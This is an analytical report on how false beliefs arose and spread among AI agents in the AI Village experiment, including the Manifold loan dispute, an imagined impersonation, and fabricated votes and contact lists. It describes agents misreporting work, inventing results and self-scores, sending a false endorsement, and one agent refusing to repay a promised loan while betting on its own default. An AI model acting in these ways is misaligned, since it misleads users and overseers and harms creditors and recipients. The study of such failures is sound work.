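Agents can also agree on a false belief because their notes all lack the same information. AI Village's essay reports that the agents once convinced themselves that the staff had not spoken to them in two months. They may have failed to record the messages, since agents relying on notes can't tell an unrecorded event from one that never happened. The records they do keep may also not support what they believe. In the case of the hallucinated document that Kozobarich describes, the agents' logs proved that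 they had searched for and discussed it, but not that it had ever existed.

### The unpaid loan

In August 2026, several agents began to treat the collection of a debt as an attack. AI Digest had given the agents individual goals that summer. Claude Opus 4.6 had to earn as much mana (Ṁ) as it could on Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses mana as play money. Claude Opus 4.5 was trying to gain readers on the blogging site Substack. GLM-5.2, a text-only model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was trying to maximise the wellbeing of AIs.

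According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that agent started with Ṁ500 and accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000, which Opus 4.5 relayed. The fullest account of what followed comes from an outside observer, floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. These are the main events, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Opus 4.6 says "I absolutely intend to repay" |
| 6 August, 11:51 | Opus 4.6 realises its money is tied up in bets and considers selling some at a loss |
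| 13:55 | Opus 4.5 asks three Manifold users for money; right afterwards, someone takes mana from Opus 4.6's account |
| 14:24 | A user, crthpl, asks through Opus 4.5 that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the creditor, Bayesian; Opus 4.6 refuses |
| 15:16 | GLM-5.2 warns Opus 4.6 that crthpl has repeated the demand |
| 15:24 | GLM-5.2 tells the chat about a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" |
| 15:57 | Opus 4.6 rewrites a memory note about spam, which now tells it to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
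| 7 August, 9:42 | Opus 4.5 rereads its own messages and suspects that somebody has hacked it |
| 12:07 | Opus 4.6 refuses to repay, even if someone gives it the full amount |

All the times in the table except the first come from floomf2653, who links most of them to the Village's replay. The time codes in those links match the table. In one passage, GLM-5.2 watches Opus 4.6's account on 5 August, but the link leads to the afternoon of 6 August.

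The theft was real. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.6 had left its Manifold token, which works like a password, in a file that others could read. Somebody used it to take Ṁ1,765 and later returned the money. floomf2653 adds that this was "white hat" hacking, meant to expose a weakness, not to do harm. Half an hour after the theft, Opus 4.6 had good reason to refuse a stranger's request relayed by another agent. It said crthpl could email it directly.

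crthpl then wrote to it directly, though on Manifold and not by email. GLM-5.2 filed this under "Pattern 14", the agents' label for social engineering, as a case of "channel-switching to re-attempt refused pressure". But Opus 4.6 had itself asked for direct contact.

Users also put real pressure on the agent. Bayesian used the word "scam", more users joined in, and floomf2653 considers some of the messages malicious. But Opus 4.6 did owe the money, and most of the people writing had a financial stake in its repayment, so they had reason to complain without organising a campaign. The only evidence of coordination in GLM-5.2's quoted messages is that several people wanted the same thing.

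Three of the agents later reinterpreted some of this pressure in a draft post. They wrote that one user had given Opus 4.6 Ṁ5,000 and dozens more had given Ṁ10 each, and called the gifts a spontaneous effort to restore the stolen money. floomf2653 points out that Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a message. The small gifts were fees for messages telling Opus 4.6 to pay, and the large one came with a request to use it for the loan. If the draft is right that the balance had passed Ṁ5,800 by morning, Opus 4.6 could have sent the Ṁ5,150 it was being asked for and still had more than it started with.

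### The hack that had not happened

On the morning of 7 August, Opus 4.5 found a message from a user called aydi offering to cover the debt. It called this "VERY suspicious". Then it saw that its own account had already told aydi that Opus 4.6 should send everything to Bayesian. It wrote in its reasoning, "I don't remember sending those specific messages."

According to floomf2653, Opus 4.5 had sent the messages. The day before, it had passed crthpl's demand to the other agents and to aydi. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told crthpl and another user but forgot to tell aydi, so its conversation with aydi contained the demand without the refusal. By then the agents had all accepted the story that Opus 4.6 was resisting a campaign, so a message from Opus 4.5 supporting the campaign's main demand seemed to come from somebody else.

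There was some reason to suspect a hack, because a real theft had happened the day before. But Opus 4.5 had also posted crthpl's demand in the group chat, so asking the history search tool about that afternoon could have found it. The tool would at least have shown that Opus 4.5 was passing the demand on at the time.

In November 2025, Opus 4.5 found a blog reply it did not remember writing and concluded that an earlier version of itself had written it. In August it again found messages it didn't remember, but by then the agents already had a category for deception by outsiders, and it reached a different conclusion.

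GLM-5.2 accepted the claim, and the draft post listed the alleged impersonation as Instance 66 of Pattern 14. The repeated demand from the previous afternoon had been Instance 58. The growing list made the pattern look better established, but the agents were using the pattern to decide what to add to the list. Opus 4.5's announcement of the impersonation, GLM-5.2's agreement and the entry in the draft post all rested on one agent's failure to remember what it had sent.

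AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* describes an agent that is careful about small facts and publicly corrects itself, but has trouble questioning its larger projects. That fits its conduct here, where GLM-5.2 recorded the minute when crthpl wrote but did not question whether a creditor's demand belonged in a catalogue of attacks.

### Whether the memory line caused the refusal

floomf2653 thinks the theft, GLM-5.2's warning and the new memory line led directly to Opus 4.6's decision not to pay. The timing supports this, since Opus 4.6 had been looking for ways to raise the money that same morning. The wording of the new line matters too. "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" is an instruction, so an agent can follow it without ever asking whether there was a campaign.

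But Opus 4.6 gave a different reason when it refused, saying that paying would "gut my balance and directly contradict my goal". Its goal was to accumulate mana, so if it took that literally, it had a motive to default that had nothing to do with pressure. According to AI Digest, it also bet against its own repayment on Manifold, which gave it another reason not to pay. The memory line may have made the refusal easier, or Opus 4.6 may have found it a convenient description of a debt it no longer wanted to pay.

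AI Digest's machine-written histories confirm the loan, the theft, the promise and the refusal. They also confirm that Opus 4.5 announced an impersonation. They mention that a reader later attributed this to missing context, but that reader is probably floomf2653. GLM-5.2's influence, the change to the memory line and the explanation of the forgotten messages therefore rest on floomf2653's account alone. floomf2653 quotes only Opus 4.6's memory, so the claim that the campaign had also become fixed in the other agents' memory files is inferred from how those agents behaved. The memory entries in AI Digest's dataset could confirm or refute it.

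Opus 4.6 ended the goal with Ṁ44.25 in cash and about 45 open bets. On the final reflection day it looked up the loan episode in the Village's history, which suggests that its own memory no longer contained a usable account of it. It then wrote that it had promised to repay the loan, "flatly refused" to do so, and bet on its own default for profit.

### Explanations that absorb failed checks

A false belief should weaken when an agent looks for evidence and finds none, but it hardly does if the agent also believes that something is hiding the evidence. In the earlier example, where each search had an even chance of missing the file, four failed searches cut an agent's confidence from 90% to 36%. If the agent instead thinks each search has a 95% chance of missing the file because of access faults, four failures lower its confidence only to 88%, and twenty lower it to 76%.

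Some access faults were real. In August 2025 only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could type into a Google Form that the agents had made. According to AI Digest, they traced the problem to a bug in the version of Firefox that the others were using. But a few weeks later the agents found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. Some of the other 52% may also have been false, because a second agent can repeat the first one's mistake.

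Gemini 2.5 Pro treated evidence of its own mistake as a new bug. It hallucinated a chat icon on its toolbar, and when it clicked there, the calculator opened. It should have concluded that the icon was not a chat icon, but the mishap became known as the "chat-to-calculator bug", according to AI Village's essay. In December 2025, Gemini accepted that its catalogue of faults came from its own mistakes, and recorded this in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". But by May 2026 it was reporting a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack", which AI Digest's summary attributes to an ordinary disk problem.

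o3 had a similar theory by the time it left. Its last memory file, dated 28 November 2025, lists as part of its mission to "preserve proof of multi-container divergence". A container is a closed-off software environment, and o3 presumably meant that the agents' environments no longer matched. Like Opus 4.6's instruction about the campaign, this turns a belief into a task. An agent that reads it will look after the proof and may never ask whether there is any.

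A weak version of the theory was true. Each agent had its own computer, so a file saved on one did not appear on another, and the Firefox problem suggests that their software also differed. An agent can also work from an old copy of a shared repository until it downloads the latest changes. The stronger version, that agents saw different contents when they opened the same up-to-date online file, would need much better evidence, and AI Digest's account of o3 contains none. It isn't clear from the mission statement which version o3 believed.

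The record also doesn't show who shared the theory. *The Best Lack All Conviction* reports that in o3's last week, other agents spent much of their time helping it debug a repository left over from the poverty goal. So o3 could still draw others into its work, but an agent can help repair a configuration file without believing in divergence. The chat log for those days would show whether anyone else used the term.

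### o3's search for the August document

Access problems also gave o3 a reason to keep looking for a document dated 15 August 2025. According to AI Digest, it spent Days 132 to 143 scrolling through a spreadsheet's version history to find it. But Day 132 was 11 August, so o3 cannot have begun by looking for something from the 15th. AI Digest's summaries and o3's own messages point to separate searches:

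| Dates in 2025 | What o3 was looking for | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 12 August | Apparently a 27 July version of a benchmark spreadsheet | Google Sheets version history |
| 18 to 22 August | A link to the "Environment Matrix" spreadsheet of 15 August | Browser history and the benchmark scoresheet |
| From 25 August | The same spreadsheet | Firefox history |

The first search was for an old version of a spreadsheet that o3 could open, so that version may well have existed. The second search led Binksmith to conclude that the spreadsheet being sought had probably never existed. AI Digest's page on the preceding holiday gives some reason to doubt that conclusion, because it reports that o3 made an "environment matrix" between 13 and 15 August, which listed the agents' browser set-ups while they were investigating the broken form.

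So o3 probably did not invent the matrix out of nothing. It may have made a table in the chat or in a report and later remembered it as a Google spreadsheet. If its memory note was only "Environment Matrix, 15 August", o3 would have had the name and the date but not the kind of file, and would then have searched for the wrong thing. The spreadsheet may also have existed and o3 couldn't find it. And because the Claude model that wrote the page worked from what the agents said, o3 may have announced a matrix it had never made.

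The record does not show which of these happened. None of AI Digest's accounts mentions another agent joining the search, so the search seems to have taken up only o3's time. The screenshots from 13 to 15 August would show whether o3 ever created the spreadsheet.

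## What exposed the errors, and when a check was itself wrong

Most of the Village's false beliefs came to light when an organiser corrected the agents, a viewer or reader objected, another agent opened the source, or somebody studied the logs afterwards. No published account explains what ended o3's search for its August spreadsheet, though. Sometimes the correction was itself wrong. On 27 November 2025, one agent's faulty check convinced another that it had imagined writing a reply that was on its blog all along.

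### Organisers

Organisers can see every agent's messages and memory, and the agents usually believe what they say. One organiser noticed within about ten minutes that o4-mini was making things up. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts that all four agents searched for the 93-person contact list for four days. Viewers told them that the list had never existed, but they kept searching until, probably, Binksmith's message about the lost sign-ups stopped them.

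But the agents don't always listen to organisers either. In the first week of September 2025 their goal was to debate one another, but they spent much of the week documenting supposed bugs. Binksmith repeatedly told them to get back to the debates. According to AI Digest, they carried on, even though they had failed to reproduce almost half of the bugs. A month later they were again blaming the platform for what were mostly their own mistakes.

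One difference is that Binksmith's message in June was about a particular event. Binksmith wrote that no responses had been lost, and an agent that believed this had nothing left to look for. An agent that is told to stop documenting bugs, or learns that half of the old ones weren't real, can still think that the next failed click is a real bug.

### Viewers and readers

During the merchandise competition of summer 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and that its store had landing pages on Instagram and Google. According to Tekofsky, a fan of the Village emailed Sonnet to point out that none of this had happened. AI Digest closed the chat to viewers partway through the competition, so email may have been the only way left to reach the agent.

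The supposed recipients could not have made this correction, because they didn't know that an agent claimed to have emailed them. The fan could watch Sonnet's screen on the Village website and compare what Sonnet did with what it said. Anyone could also look for the landing pages.

The fan may have gone slightly too far, since Sonnet may have sent emails that bounced. Sonnet could have settled this by checking its sent folder for the messages and its inbox for bounce notices.

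Readers have also caught errors in what the agents publish. According to AI Digest, in 2026 a reader called Kira listed seven errors in "Better Ruins", a post on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, and Opus published a dated correction. Such a list is easy to act on because the agent can compare each item with the sentence it refers to. When viewers said in 2025 that the contact list did not exist, their claim was harder to check because the agents had no text that could prove a list had never existed.

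The people who received the false Heifer endorsement were in a worse position than any of these readers because they had only the email. To expose the claim, one of them would have had to ask Heifer about a stranger's tool, and none is known to have done so.

### The vote on o3's leadership

The clearest case of an agent correcting a colleague comes from the event goal of May and June 2025, when viewers urged the agents to hold an election over whether o3 should stay in charge. The agents first voted among themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted for o3, Claude Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. With the vote tied 1–1, o3 concluded that it should stay on by default and drew up a list of pros and cons to support this.

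Some viewers were not convinced and pushed for a public vote, and o3 then made up the result. It gave up the position only after Sonnet read the real tally, in which 9 of the 13 votes were against it.

Sonnet had voted for o3, so its count went against its own side. That makes the count more credible and shows that an agent that says yes to nearly every request can still contradict a colleague. Sonnet did not take the same care with the contact list, where it created the file it was supposed to find. One possible reason is that somebody had asked for a tally of the vote, and Sonnet only had to read it. There was no contact list to open, and Sonnet took the missing file as something it should create.

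The fake result would have been hard to keep up anyway, because the viewers who voted could also have checked the numbers. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents set up a rotating leadership in the holiday week after the event. The vote may have led to this, but the timeline doesn't connect the two.

### DeepSeek's GitHub comments

By 2026, some agents regularly checked other agents' work. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, exposed a false report of finished work by DeepSeek-V3.2, whose goal from July to November was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. DeepSeek scored its own success, and at one point it announced "Relationship quality at 84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". The percentage is 84.25 divided by 40, so its three decimal places add no information about any relationship.

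Checking a specific claim had more effect on DeepSeek's score than objecting to its scoring method. According to AI Digest, GPT-5.1, GLM-5.2 and another agent repeatedly warned DeepSeek about scoring relationships. DeepSeek apologised, rephrased what it was doing and went on counting. It then reported that it had posted "7 technical comments" on software projects on GitHub and that someone who maintains one of the projects had replied. Opus 4.8 checked and found that nothing had been posted, and DeepSeek's score fell from 98 to about 30.

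*An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026), an article in The Stochastic Parrot, a news site written by AI models, gives a more dramatic version of this story. It dates the episode to 17 September and reports that the score rose from 35 to 98.2 in under four hours. AI Digest's page confirms the score of 98 and the fall, but not the date or the rise.

The article also reports that DeepSeek's logs contain links to three comments that GitHub can no longer find. If that is right, DeepSeek may have posted something that GitHub or a maintainer later removed. Opus 4.8 would then have established only that no comment was visible, not that DeepSeek never posted one. GitHub's own records could show whether it did.

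### Errors the agents found themselves

In September 2025 the agents spent two weeks designing and running an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They recruited 39 of the 126 participants they needed, then discovered that they had never built in the experimental conditions, the differences in treatment that the study was meant to compare. Anyone who had taken the survey twice before recruitment began, once for each condition, would have noticed this.

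A failing test can show that work is unfinished without showing why. That November, o3 and several other agents tried to repair an automated build left over from the poverty goal. GitHub ran the build after each attempt, and it failed at least 17 times in a row. According to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), one reason was that o3 had been editing a copy of the file in a duplicate folder, so its changes never reached the repository. The agents named this the "Ghost Fix". They could have found it much sooner by checking whether an edit had changed the file on GitHub.

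Agents can also misread the right source. In 2026 Opus 4.5 lost about 140 games against a computer at Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. It reported one of these losses as a win because the screen showed "Ha ha, I won". It later corrected itself after working out that the computer displayed this message when the computer won.

### Later studies of the logs

AI Digest's staff exposed the Heifer endorsements by reading the agents' emails and memories. The archive of AI Digest's newsletter, AI Village (2026), dates Tekofsky's article on them to 21 November 2025, 23 days after the agents found Heifer's refusal. The campaign was over by then, so the article could inform the public and the organisers but could not stop any of the emails.

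A false claim can also remain in other records after a study exposes it. Binksmith's article of 28 August 2025 showed that Claude Opus 4.1's Mahjong win was imaginary, but in mid-November AI Digest's own timeline still credited the agent with it.

floomf2653 took a different approach in August 2026 and addressed a reconstruction of the supposed hacking of Opus 4.5 to the agents themselves, with links to the replay. That gave the agents a chance to check it step by step. AI Digest's page on Opus 4.5 mentions that a reader put the episode down to missing context, but not whether Opus came to agree.

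These are the main episodes in order. The last column distinguishes, where possible, between ending a belief and only exposing it.

| Date | First claim | Agents affected | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | o4-mini: the story has a master draft | Unknown | About 10 minutes | An organiser's message |
| May or June 2025 | o3: it won the public vote | Unknown | Unknown | Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the tally |
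| June 2025 | o3: a list of 93 contacts exists | All four | About four days | Probably Binksmith's message |
| June or July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: outreach sent, landing pages live | Unknown | Unknown | Exposed by a fan's email |
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: faulty software has trapped it | Gemini and an unknown number of others | Two weeks | What Tekofsky calls a mental health intervention |
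| August 2025 | o3: its matrix is in a spreadsheet | o3 | At least a week | Unknown |
| 18 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1: it won at Mahjong | Unknown | Unknown | Exposed by Binksmith's article |
| September 2025 | Unknown agent: the experiment is ready to run | The whole group | Up to two weeks | The agents noticed the missing conditions |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: Heifer "validated" the screener | Four Claudes and GPT-5 | At least three days | Exposed by Tekofsky's article |
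| 27 November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: a reader's comment and Opus 4.5's reply don't exist | Both agents | 67 minutes | A reader's objection |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5: somebody impersonated it | Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Exposed by floomf2653 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2: it posted seven comments | Unknown | Unknown | Claude Opus 4.8 looked for them |

The table suggests that errors end sooner when somebody checks the source right away, but the sample is biased because it contains only errors that somebody caught and thought worth describing in an article. It leaves out false claims that nobody ever checked, and probably most of those that an agent corrected within a minute. The durations also measure different things, since the four days are how long the agents searched for the contact list, while the 67 minutes are the time from an announcement to its correction.

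### The reply that did exist

In late November 2025 the agents' goal was to start blogs on Substack. Opus 4.5 had joined on 25 November, in the middle of the work on o3's broken build, and wrote a post about that work called "The YAML Debugging Saga" (YAML is a format for configuration files). A reader asked in a comment whether Opus's training to follow instructions made it too "gullible" for long tasks where other agents could tell it what to do.

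Opus answered the comment on the morning of 27 November. What happened next took about an hour and a half, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:29 | Opus 4.5 mentions the comment in an update to the group chat |
| 10:41 | Sonnet 4.5 tells the chat that it will answer the comment, which it believes is on its own blog |
| 10:46 | Opus reports that it has replied |
| 10:54 | Sonnet has searched its own four posts and announces a "fourth false completion" |
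| 10:57 | Opus tells the chat that its reply may have been a hallucination |
| 10:58 | Opus points out that the comment would be on its own post, and sets out to check |
| Soon after | Opus opens an empty reply form, concludes that it never replied, and replies again |
| Before noon | Opus finds both replies, then publishes a post that still says it imagined the first |
| 12:01 | After a reader called Ashika objects, Opus tells the chat that it did not hallucinate |

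Opus's report at 10:46 was true, so the false report that morning was Sonnet's announcement that there had been a false completion.

### Confusion between the Claudes

Sonnet's mistake began before it searched for anything. At 10:41 it introduced the comment with "As I mentioned earlier", but Opus had mentioned it, twelve minutes before. Sonnet apparently mistook Opus's chat message for its own. It then looked for the comment on "my Substack", which was the wrong blog.

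Sonnet's own announcement contained the evidence against this. It quoted Opus's report, which placed the comment on the "YAML Post", a post on Opus's blog. Sonnet accurately reported that none of its own posts had such a comment, but then treated this as evidence that the comment didn't exist anywhere.

Like Sonnet, Opus 4.1 mistakenly thought the comment was addressed to it, and it wrote a post in response. The agents' names differ only in a word or a number, and each writes about its work in the first person, so a line such as "I replied on my blog" looks much the same whichever Claude wrote it. The mistake would have been much less likely if an agent had named its own blog and linked to the comment.

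### The empty reply form

Opus noticed the problem with Sonnet's search within minutes and correctly explained that the comment would be on Opus's own post, not Sonnet's. But Opus had already told the chat that it might have hallucinated, and it went to check whether its reply existed.

Substack showed a comment icon with the number 1 beside it. Opus clicked the icon and got a form with the words "Leave a reply...". In its chain of thought, it concluded that there was no reply and that this was a "confirmed hallucination". But the form was for writing a new comment, so it would have been empty no matter how many replies Opus had posted, and the 1 on the icon suggested that there was a comment.

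Other agents had similar trouble with the site that week. According to AI Digest, o3 saw 9 comments on one of its posts and Claude Haiku 4.5 saw 7, while GPT-5.1 saw the heading "10 comments" with none below it. Some agents concluded that they were in "divergent realities". They more likely loaded the page at different times or opened different views of it, since new comments kept arriving and Substack doesn't show the full thread in every view.

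Neither search should have changed Opus's mind, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose Opus was 95% sure that it had replied, which is odds of 19 to 1. New evidence should multiply those odds by

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{replied})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{did not reply})}$$

Sonnet would have found nothing on its own blog whether or not Opus had replied on another, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. The same goes for the empty form. Opus would have had good reason to worry if it had opened the full thread, where it would see an existing reply 98% of the time, and found nothing. The fraction would then be 0.02, and Opus's confidence that it had replied would have dropped from 95% to about 28%.

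### Deference to Sonnet's warning

Opus had been in the Village for two days, and Sonnet for almost two months. Sonnet's message was also alarming. Sonnet wrote the headline in capital letters, counted the supposed error as the fourth of the day, and warned that agents "can sincerely believe" they have done things that never happened. Opus did not remember writing the reply, so it could not answer from memory. The reader's question had just raised the possibility that Opus was gullible, which may have made it more willing to find fault with itself.

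But deference can't be the whole explanation, since Opus checked for itself. If the icon had opened the thread, Opus would have seen its reply and probably ended the episode around 11:00. Sonnet's warning made Opus look for a hallucination, and the form seemed to confirm one. To separate the two causes, researchers could show fresh copies of Opus 4.5 the same screenshots with and without Sonnet's message, and count how often each group concludes that the reply is missing.

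Opus also ignored evidence from that morning about its own mistakes. It had replied twice to several comments on its first post because it forgot it had already answered them. So a reply it didn't remember writing was more likely to be one it had forgotten than one it had imagined.

Before publishing its post, "The Gullibility Problem", Opus had seen both replies on the page. It even mentioned in the post that an "earlier version" of itself had answered 34 minutes before the second reply. Yet it kept the claim that it had hallucinated and treated the reply it had found as a complication. A reader had to point out that Opus hadn't imagined the reply, since it was on the page.

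Opus then called the episode a "false-NEGATIVE", meaning that it had failed to detect something real. That is correct but leaves out Sonnet's part in the error. Opus had written a post about its own gullibility because it believed Sonnet's mistaken warning.

Its correction in the chat is also missing from AI Digest's page on the agent, which was still being updated in December 2026. The page reports that Opus logged "False Completion Instance #4" when it suspected it had never posted a reply, but doesn't say that the suspicion was wrong. The number probably comes from Sonnet's count.

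### What a sound check would have required

Sonnet needed only the address of the comment. It could have asked Opus for a link or opened the post that Opus had named, and either step would have led it to the comment and the reply together.

Opus needed a view of the page that would show its reply if there was one. A simple way to test a view is to see whether it shows a comment that certainly exists. The reader's comment was under the post, so if a view didn't show it, Opus couldn't use that view to look for its own reply. Laboratories do the same with a positive control, a sample that should test positive. If it doesn't, they don't trust negative results from the other samples.

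AI Digest also keeps nearly every screenshot from the agents' computer sessions, so a person could have gone back to the session before 10:46 and seen Opus type the reply. Opus couldn't review its past sessions as easily, but it could have looked for the reply in its blog's activity feed or asked the reader.

Both agents announced their conclusions too early. Sonnet told the whole group about a false completion before asking the one agent that could explain the discrepancy. Opus raised the alarm about itself before looking at the post. Neither announcement was urgent, since finding out an hour later that the reply was missing would have done no harm.

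### A true accusation withdrawn

A few months later, the same two agents disagreed again, and Opus 4.5 again gave up a correct claim. In Kozobarich's account of the early 2026 saboteur game, Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a routine progress update in the chat that it had rolled a 1 and was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 noticed at once, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything.

Claude Opus 4.6 then produced timestamped logs that showed the message. Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat: "Internal memory ≠ chat messages." Some agents looked for the message and couldn't find it. Others began to doubt the logs, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

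Unlike in November, Sonnet had a motive to mislead this time, because a saboteur who is found out loses its turn. But its argument worked in a similar way both times. Agents do sometimes report work they haven't done, and an agent's memory is separate from the chat, but in each case the other agents let the general truth outweigh evidence about the particular message.

The group had the right evidence in the logs. The agents who failed to find the message should have asked Opus 4.6 where to look, and then whether the text at that time was in the chat or in Sonnet's memory. Failed searches by several agents add little evidence if all the agents look in the wrong place.

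### Patterns in blank space

GPT-5 was expelled from the same game after a check that was almost certain to find something. Kozobarich explains that DeepSeek-V3.2 assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spacing in the badly indented script and got the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG. It found the word "EGG" there and took the string for a possible hidden signature.

The string has 14 letters, each either E or G. Only 1,596 of the 16,384 possible strings don't contain "EGG", so if both letters were equally likely, a random string would contain it about 90% of the time. DeepSeek could also have swapped the two letters if its first attempt had failed, which would have raised the chance further. Real indentation isn't random, but the calculation shows that finding "EGG" meant little.

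Trying DeepSeek's method on a few other agents' scripts would have exposed the problem by showing how often the method found a message that didn't exist. Opus had needed the opposite test in November, to check whether its method could find a reply that did exist.

### Errors by the checkers of 2026

Agents whose job is to check others also report false results. In a November 2026 project to count AI agents on the internet, DeepSeek posted an audit that found "1,059 violations", then admitted that it had used the wrong algorithm. It also reported seven successes in a row in a mathematics project, based on the wrong script and a running time of 43 seconds. A rerun took 563.9 seconds. DeepSeek later admitted that it had only simulated some of the experiments it said it had run for another agent, Kimi K2.6, because it had no access to the models involved.

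AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes Opus 4.8, which caught DeepSeek's missing comments, as the Village's "quality inspector". Opus 4.8 also made errors, such as announcing that it had published 4,634 poems when three of the texts were duplicates. Other agents audited its account of its work and corrected it downward, and Opus 4.8 published their corrections.

Opus 4.8 also had to warn the group about an earlier confirmation that chapter 2,124 of a long story was live on the web. The confirmation cited a commit number, the identifier that GitHub and similar services give to each saved change. According to the warning, which AI Digest quotes, no such commit existed in the main version of the project. To a reader of the chat, a commit number looks like proof that somebody has checked, much as o3's file hashes did in 2025, but another agent still has to look it up, which takes seconds.

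## What reduced the spread: removals, rules and newer models

Since 2025, AI Digest has removed o3, restricted the agents' emails to strangers, split the chat into two rooms and kept adding newer models. The agents have also adopted their own checking routines. Many of these changes overlapped, and nobody has counted false claims before and after any of them, so the best evidence of their effects is which errors continued after each change.

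### o3's removal

o3's last working day was 28 November 2025, five and a half months after Binksmith's message about the lost sign-ups. Tekofsky writes that AI Digest removed it "after months of repeatedly spreading hallucinated information".

By the time o3 left, other agents were starting the best-known errors. o3's invented vote result, contact list and spreadsheet search all date from May to August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started the Heifer endorsements in October and, the day before o3 left, the false alarm about Claude Opus 4.5's blog reply. Removing o3 in June would have prevented the search for the contact list, but probably not the endorsements or the false alarm.

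Errors also kept spreading after o3 was gone. The agents voted out GPT-5 in early 2026 based on a pattern in blank space, and in August two of them came to believe someone had impersonated Opus 4.5. By then DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest detected rate of duping other agents, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, but AI Digest kept it in the Village. Binksmith wrote in June 2026 that AI Digest had not needed to retire a disruptive agent for many months.

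The whole group seems to have become less likely to spend days looking for something an agent had invented, as AI Digest has not described a later case. But Opus 4.5 joined three days before o3 left, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 arrived soon afterwards, and the agents moved on to goals such as a chess tournament, which gave them little reason to look for contacts or a budget. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

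Removing an agent also leaves its writing in place. o3's final memory file, which AI Digest reproduces in part, lists plans for an archive of its files, a recovery guide and farewell documents on "coordinated fragmentation". o3 was still rebuilding the archive about ten minutes before it retired. Other agents kept any notes they had made on its claims, and a retired agent can return with its memory intact. The Village also lost the winner of its September debate competition.

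### The therapy week and its advice

From 29 September to 3 October 2025, the agents' goal was to help one another overcome recurring problems. That week, o3 suggested that colleagues ask it whether anyone else could reproduce a supposed bug. The agents wrote their remedies into a "Mutual-Aid Playbook", and AI Digest credits the week with some changes in behaviour. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked for more than 175 minutes without posting in the chat.

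The following week, the agents again spent much of their time fighting supposed platform bugs that were mostly their own mistakes. They had already tried the reproduction test in early September. Almost half of their reported bugs failed it, but the agents did not become much more cautious then either. The advice was sound, but there is no sign that it reduced false bug reports.

An earlier rule worked for a while. The organisers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to assume by default that a failure was its own error. Binksmith reports that Gemini performed better as long as this instruction was at the top of its memory. But Gemini rewrote its memory many times, and by August 2025 the instruction had disappeared and Gemini had gone back to regularly blaming bugs for its failures.

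AI Digest can avoid this problem by putting a rule in the prompt, which the agent cannot rewrite. By June 2026, the Gemini agents' prompts included a rule to look up an element's exact position on the screen before clicking it. This can reduce misclicks even if Gemini never accepts that it misclicks. Even with this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro still believed that month that its environment was hostile.

### Figures marked "verified"

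In April 2026, the agents marked the Village's first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders. Kozobarich reports that they worried people would not trust a fundraiser run by AI, so they adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". The motto meant that donors should check the payment links and public totals and did not have to trust the agents.

The agents accordingly described many of their figures as "verified" or "confirmed":

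| Date in 2026 | What the agents announced |
|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 from 2 donors, "verified" |
| 7 April | $115 from 3 supporters, "confirmed" |
| 9 April | $205 from 5 supporters, "officially verified" |
| Evidently 10 April | $235 from 6 supporters, beating last year's $232 |
| 14 April or later | $320 from 12 donors, "verified"; last year's total was really about $1,984 |

For donations, the labels reflected a real check. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) wrote on a forum that the campaign's page took its total directly from two donation platforms, Every.org and DonorDrive. The agents' post *We hit $205 raised!*, published by AI Village, links to the platforms' live data so that anyone can check the total. AI Village's campaign page on Every.org shows $505 from 16 supporters, while AI Digest gives the final result as $510 from 17. A $5 donation, made later or through DonorDrive, would account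 for the difference.

The benchmark of $232 had no such source. The agents had seen it on a page belonging to one of the Claude Sonnets and mistaken it for the whole Village's total from 2025. The figure may well have been correct for that page, in which case no agent hallucinated it. gemini-3-1-pro then published *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* on Dev.to, a site for programmers, announcing that the new campaign had beaten the benchmark by $3, although it had raised only about 12% of the previous year's total.

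In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar describe this kind of progression in a controlled setting. They planted false facts at the first stage of a chain of agents. The facts turned into calculations, then narrative prose and finally approved conclusions. The measured chance of an error escaping was 24.6% at the first handoff and 48.3% at the second. In the charity campaign, the false total led to a calculated margin of $3 and then to a claim of victory. The subtraction was correct, so checking it alone would not have revealed the false total.

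Binksmith gave the agents the right total on 14 April, and they accepted it immediately. gemini-3-1-pro published a correction in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, with the amount for each of the two 2025 charities. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a machine-written summary, says the agents had believed the wrong figure "for weeks", although the campaign was then less than two weeks old.

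The agents could easily have found the error themselves, since AI Digest's public timeline gives the total of $1,984 and they could search the Village's history. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 kept itself busy during the campaign by searching the history repeatedly. The agents had a good method for checking donations but did not apply it to the number they compared those donations with.

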